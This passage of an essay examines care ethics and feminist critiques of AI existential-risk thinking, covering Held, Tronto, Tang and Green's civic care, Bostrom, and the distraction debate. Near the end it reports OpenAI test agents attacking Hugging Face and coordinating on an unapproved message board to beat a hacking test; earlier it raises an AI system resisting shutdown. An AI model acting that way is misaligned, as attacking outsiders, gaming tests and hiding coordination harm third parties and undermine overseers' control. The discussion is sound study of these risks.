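While Wajcman and Young doubt that anyone can judge from no particular standpoint, Held doubts that people should always try to be impartial. One of her examples is a father who is also a teacher with a gift for helping troubled children. He might do more good overall by staying late at school and leaving his own young child in other people's care. A more lenient impartial rule might permit all parents to go home. Held thinks such a rule would still get his reason wrong, because he goes home for the sake of this child and the trust between them. If her relational view of persons is right and this relationship can oblige him without a general rule, impartial judgement cannot be the whole of morality.

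This is plausible for fathers, but it doesn't help much with the lender. If an employee's daughter applies for a loan, the employee should pass the file to a colleague, and most people would agree because they want the decision to be impartial. Held, who gives justice priority in law, could agree too. Her argument shows that impartialism is an incomplete account of family life, but it does not show that a lender, or a company writing rules for a chatbot, should be partial.

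### Caring for people one will never meet

Care can also favour people who are close to us. Engineers meet their colleagues every day and hear from customers who complain in a language they understand, but they may never hear from people a system harms in another country. The designers of a system with a billion users cannot know each of them.

Van Grunsven, Marin and colleagues (2023), in *How Engineers Can Care from a Distance*, compare engineers with nurses to see what sort of care is possible. They retell an observer's account of Tina, who has just started work at a Norwegian hospital, caring for a pregnant woman who cannot stop vomiting. Tina whispers, watches the woman's face while checking the drip, and helps her take a small mouthful of water. Later she brings a moisture stick in iced water so that the woman can at least have the taste. An engineer designing a bridge cannot respond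 in this way to everyone who will cross it, and van Grunsven and colleagues think that such attention to particular people is contrary to the nature of engineering.

They suggest two substitutes. In *generalised care*, engineers attend to a few people as representatives of a larger group. In *universalised care*, they respond to the vulnerability we all share because we depend on technology. Generalised care works only if somebody chooses the representatives well. Universalised care covers everybody, but it is hard to tell apart from impartialism, since it responds to people regardless of who they are. Both need a limit. *The social ascription of obligations to engineers* points out that nobody could meet an unlimited duty to avoid harm, and that engineers have to find out what the people they put at risk expect of them.

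Impartial rules matter most to people whom nobody cares about, such as a prisoner without visitors or a refugee whose neighbours would like her to leave. Held replies that people will respect each other's rights only if they already care enough to see one another as members of the same community. Held has a point, since a right on paper does little good if no official enforces it. But the refugee needs the rule most when officials dislike her, and they then have to enforce it out of a sense of duty because they don't care about her.

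Tronto's reply is more political. She accepts that care tends towards parochialism and thinks it needs a theory of justice and democratic institutions to correct this. In her view, citizens should decide together who cares for whom, and those who receive care should take part. This answers much of the objection. But it also brings impartialism back, because citizens in a democracy each get one vote regardless of who loves them.

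### Civic care as a test

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former minister for digital affairs, and Caroline Green, who works on social care at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have tried to use Tronto's ideas to guide AI. They do not belong to the Cambridge group. In a podcast, *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025), they describe an approach they call civic care, which has six parts: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. The first four are the qualities Tronto pairs with her original phases, solidarity belongs to her fifth phase, and symbiosis is an addition.

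Tang starts from the problem that chatbots flatter their users. They learned to do this because companies trained them on ratings from individual people, who tend to approve of answers that flatter them. An attentive developer would begin by asking what the affected communities need. Tang wants to use software to find statements that people who usually disagree can all accept. An "alignment assembly", a statistically representative group of the public, would then discuss what an AI system should and should not do. The company would take responsibility by publicly pledging to meet the demands it can, with deadlines and remedies.

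Competence means helping people in a way that also strengthens their ties to others. Tang's example is a tutor that makes a pupil curious and introduces her to other learners instead of doing her homework. Green describes a case where someone fell at home and a helper asked an AI system how to get them up. The system's answer was to call an ambulance, but none was available. Responsiveness would let people who have suffered such failures write the tests for the next version. Tang works with the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs a website where communities write such tests, and says people in Sri Lanka have already used the site to set out what matters locally.

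These steps help in deciding what an AI system should aim at, and they go further than Tronto's phases alone because they specify who would do what. Under solidarity, Tang sensibly calls for laws that let users take their data to a competitor, since a company has little reason to stay attentive to users who can't leave. The proposal helps less with making the system pursue those aims, which is the other half of alignment. Tang suggests training on feedback from communities instead of individuals, but a model could learn to please a community just as it learned to please a person.

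The assemblies also draw on the impartial viewpoint that care ethicists criticise. A representative sample is fair because the organisers choose people without regard to who knows or likes them. Otherwise, the assembly might consist of people already close to the company. Tang says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both run alignment assemblies, but a company that takes part in one can still ignore its recommendations. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) explores citizen juries as a similar alternative to ethics led by experts, but these juries would also need somebody with the power to act on their verdicts.

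In the boldest part of the proposal, symbiosis, Tang imagines many small AI systems named after the *kami*, the local spirits of Shinto. Each looks after the relationships in one community and has no other goal. This could turn parochialism into a design principle. Two towns that share a river, each with a system devoted only to its own residents, would still need a fair rule for dividing the water. Tang also says that people could switch a kami off "with no regret" once its community had moved on. That would be reassuring if it were true of a trained system, but developers would need to test how the system behaved when someone tried to shut it down, and have safeguards ready in case it resisted. Such testing and safeguards are protection in Tronto's sense, which she mostly leaves outside care.

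## The critique of existential risk

Safeguards of that kind matter most to people who think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. The Cambridge group's fullest criticism of the idea is a podcast episode about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term. The episode is feminist throughout, but very little of its argument comes from care ethics.

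### Bostrom's definition

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts disasters by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. A thinner ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

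In one of Bostrom's examples, somebody asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. He calls sudden extinctions like this "bangs". His definition of existential risk also covers "crunches", in which people survive but can never develop into something posthuman. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) refers instead to "technological maturity", which means nearly as much control over nature as anyone could achieve. He defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. On this account, a billion years of peace with technology slightly better than today's would be an existential catastrophe if people could never advance any further.

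### Whose catastrophe counts

The guests in The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods* are two humanities scholars who wrote *Calamity Theory* (2021), a critique of existential risk. They are astonished that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes failure to become posthuman as well as extinction. This is one of their best points, because most people who fear extinction are not afraid of staying human. But someone can agree with them and still fear extinction, since the two parts of the definition don't depend on each other.

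Schuster and Woods also object to what the definition values. It mentions only intelligent life, and they think Bostrom defines intelligence too narrowly, as scientific reasoning, and omits emotional, artistic and social intelligence. They draw on feminist work on embodiment, such as N. Katherine Hayles's, to argue that intelligence is inseparable from the body. They ask why superintelligence should not mean caring for the planet and for each other. This is the closest they come to care ethics, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's worry. His machine is dangerous because it is good at reaching its goals, and it would be just as dangerous if people refused to call that ability intelligence.

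They find it ironic that the field treats superintelligence as both its goal and the worst danger. People can consistently want a safe version of something that might kill them. The irony is more useful as a warning about motives, because someone who longs for superintelligence may accept more risk to get it than someone who could happily live without it.

McInerney begins the argument from colonial history by pointing out that the famines of the British Empire still don't count as an existential risk to the groups that suffered them. Schuster and Woods agree, and say that the original model treats past genocides as less important than an imagined cosmic disaster. They cite the Indigenous scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who finds it strange that white Europeans have begun to worry about an apocalypse when colonialism has put Indigenous peoples through one for centuries.

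Bostrom's 2002 paper only partly supports this. He classes genocide as terminal and gives the destruction of several Native American nations as an example, so he does not think the victims recovered. He also says that a disaster humanity can endure may still be extremely serious. But he then writes that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". People whose nation was destroyed have good reason to find this offensive. The claim is also doubtful as history, since conquest decided who owns much of the world's land and which languages people still speak. Still, Bostrom would need a different word for the end of everyone if "existential" covered every genocide.

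Schuster and Woods would also like discussions of existential risk to include animals. They cite the Indigenous writer Winona LaDuke, who argues that the extinction of animals always goes together with the oppression of people. Bostrom, by contrast, lists threats to biodiversity among the endurable risks. Schuster and Woods add that people who hope to align machines with human values should notice how badly humans have aligned their own values with the interests of animals. This is a fair warning about how a more powerful species may treat a weaker one, and an AI safety researcher could use it to argue for caution.

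Their complaint about consent is more practical. A well-known scholar of existential risk gave a lecture about cooling the atmosphere, perhaps by making volcanoes erupt. They say most of these volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and the lecturer said nothing about consulting them. Bostrom does mention democracy in his 2013 paper, but he only supposes that most people would favour reducing existential risk if they thought about it carefully, which is no substitute for asking the islanders. The complaint is about how to reduce a risk, however, and does not show that the risk is small. It can even support AI safety, because people who never agreed to let a company risk their lives can demand that it stop.

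McInerney herself criticises the field for imagining the future as "hyper-collective", with humanity as one mass, and yet as "strangely individual", because the person at its centre is still a liberal individual, often male and often white. She would like to see more solidarity. Held made a similar complaint about individualism, though McInerney does not name her. The criticism fits Bostrom's 2013 paper in one respect, because he assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He therefore treats humanity as a sum of separate lives and leaves out the relationships between them. The part about white men is harder to test, because it concerns whom writers have in mind, and Bostrom's sum gives such men no extra weight.

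Schuster and Woods say that the field is radical about utopia but never criticises capitalism, which they think adds to existential risk by making everyone's economic position precarious. They also point out that technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn have paid for much of the research. This funding may explain why the field neglects certain questions, but it is not evidence that the field's answers are wrong. Schuster and Woods acknowledge that many people in the field now do ordinary policy work on future threats without using Bostrom's extreme model.

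### Future lives and present ones

Bostrom's case for putting the prevention of extinction first depends on multiplying the number of possible future lives by the reduction in risk. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and a billion people live on it at any one time, each for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. In Bostrom's own example, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation, more than the Second World War killed.

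If the calculation is right, preventing an atrocity as large as any in history would matter less than reducing the risk of extinction by an amount too small to measure. Such reasoning supports longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority today. Schuster and Woods reject this reasoning because it uses an imaginary event to rewrite the significance of real history. Someone could also object that people who never exist lose nothing. Bostrom calls the resulting advice a rule of thumb and accepts that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

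There is a case for worrying about AI even if only people alive today count. There are about eight billion of them, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Counting future people makes a difference mainly when the change in risk is tiny. Without them, a one-in-a-million cut in risk saves 8,000 lives in expectation and Bostrom's smaller cut saves 80, so an aid agency might do more good with the same money. A critic of longtermism can therefore dismiss some very speculative projects, but not a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

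Care ethics gives a reason to take that danger seriously without adding anything up. The eight billion include everybody's children, patients and elderly parents. Noddings thinks the duty to care weakens with distance, but even on her view carers have a duty to the people they are already bound to. In his later paper, Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project that includes our grandchildren's lives and the cultural traditions we belong to. On Adams's view, the destruction of a single people would damage the project too, so critics of the word "ripples" could use his argument.

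The figure of 80 million is only as reliable as the 1 per cent estimate. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. But these are opinions about something that has never happened. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

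Some of the papers also assumed that an AI system would have to become conscious before it could escape control. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, though they note that publications without peer review dominate this debate. Their review gives good reason to distrust precise forecasts, but weak arguments for a risk do not show that the risk is close to zero.

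### The pause letter

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. In the podcast episode *The Future of Life's Call for a Pause on 'Giant AI'*, Drage and McInerney discuss why the long-term harms of AI get so much more attention than its immediate ones, and how race and gender affect what counts as an existential risk. They also criticise talk of an AI "race", and the habit of calling large language models "foundational", which makes the models seem inevitable. They later corrected the episode, which had wrongly named Bostrom as a founder of the institute.

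These arguments are mostly about language and power, and they don't obviously draw on care ethics. The point about inevitability is good, since a city that has built on a foundation can't easily remove it. But it doesn't fit this letter well, because the letter asked companies to stop. A six-month pause does assume that the work will resume, so the hosts could reply that the letter questioned only the speed. The letter also raised propaganda and job losses, which were near-term concerns in 2023.

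*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites the wide support for a pause as evidence that people who study present harms and people who fear extinction both object to unrestrained development. A ban on training a larger model would please someone who fears losing control of it, and might also please someone who objects to the electricity it would use.

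### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The hosts subtitled their episode "Doomsday or Distraction?" and suspected, as others did, that talk of existential risk was a distraction. *Nature*'s editors, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and wanted people to discuss present risks instead. The distraction argument holds only if talk of extinction changes something, such as how much money flows into AI, and that change takes something away from work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. It suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

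Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

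The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts. But this result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. In the first experiment, the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. In the third experiment, every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

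This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes its readers forget about biased software, but weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers eight out of ten, while a foundation that spends a million pounds on one has a million less for the other. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Drage and McInerney's complaint about who gets attention is partly about institutions, so the experiments don't refute it.

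Evidence about institutions is harder to find. Bareis and colleagues note that the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. This shows that the worry reached powerful people, but not that they dropped other concerns because of it.

Roytburg and Miller counted 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45 per cent were purely about safety and 46 per cent purely about ethics, so safety has not crowded out ethics at these conferences. The count leaves out money, jobs and influence, and two of the conferences specialise in ethics. More than four in five collaborations stayed within one group, and this separation may explain part of the quarrel between them.

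### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell was chief ethics scientist when the 2024 book came out. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board while looking for a way past a common test of hacking ability. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

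Trying to beat a test is very different from trying to exterminate humanity, and the incident does not show whether the chance of extinction is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. But it weakens the contrast between speculative and present harm. AI agents escaping their developers' control in large numbers were hypothetical when Drage and McInerney recorded their episode in 2023, but by August 2026 such agents had attacked a real company. People could investigate what the agents had done without first settling whether they were conscious. Bareis and colleagues write that nobody can prove or disprove futures in which AI escapes human control. That may be true of those futures as a whole, but people can now study parts of them, such as whether agents will cooperate in ways that nobody authorised.

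The feminist critics' questions also apply to the incident. Hugging Face never agreed to be part of OpenAI's test, which raises a problem of consent much like the one with the volcanoes. Somebody at OpenAI also decided how closely to watch the agents and how much money and time to spend containing them. Schuster and Woods would probably ask how competition between companies affected those decisions. A safety researcher would want to know why so many agents joined in. If similar agents attacked a hospital's network, its patients would need answers to both questions, whatever they thought about the distant future.

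### Different views in the group

Cave had argued against separating the two kinds of harm years earlier, in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk. They called the split between near-term and long-term camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), from outside the group, proposes one such connection, arguing that the harm AI already does to societies and their politics can make other existential risks worse. A country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news, for example, might cope badly with a deadly pandemic. If this is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, but harms such as a wrongly refused loan matter either way.

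The editors' views have since diverged. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Cave (2026) says that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. He wants these visions to be humble, given what utopian projects did in the twentieth century. Two months earlier, the publisher's description of Drage's *What If We Got AI Right?* (2026) had called utopia and apocalypse "obsessions" that get in the way of change in an industry with real problems. Drage would bring feminism, reparative justice and climate politics into the debate. They may disagree less than it seems, since both want people to decide what AI is for, but Cave starts from the possible end of the world, whereas Drage treats it as a diversion.

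Drage does not object to safety as such. Her biography in Machine Ethics' *Good tech with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney* says she uses feminist ideas to make AI "better and safer for everyone". McInerney's biography on the same page lists her as a co-author of *Reprogram*, a book due in 2026 that, according to its subtitle, explains why big technology companies are broken and how feminism can fix them.

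Sneha Revanur, who contributed to the 2024 book, has campaigned on both sides of the supposed divide between present harms and catastrophic risk. In 2020 she founded the youth group Encode Justice to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. The group later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made large companies legally liable. The governor vetoed the bill, whose framing Bareis and colleagues call alarmist. Encode Justice's interest in catastrophic risk grew out of a campaign against a present harm, although the example of one small group cannot show how a government or a foundation divides its attention.
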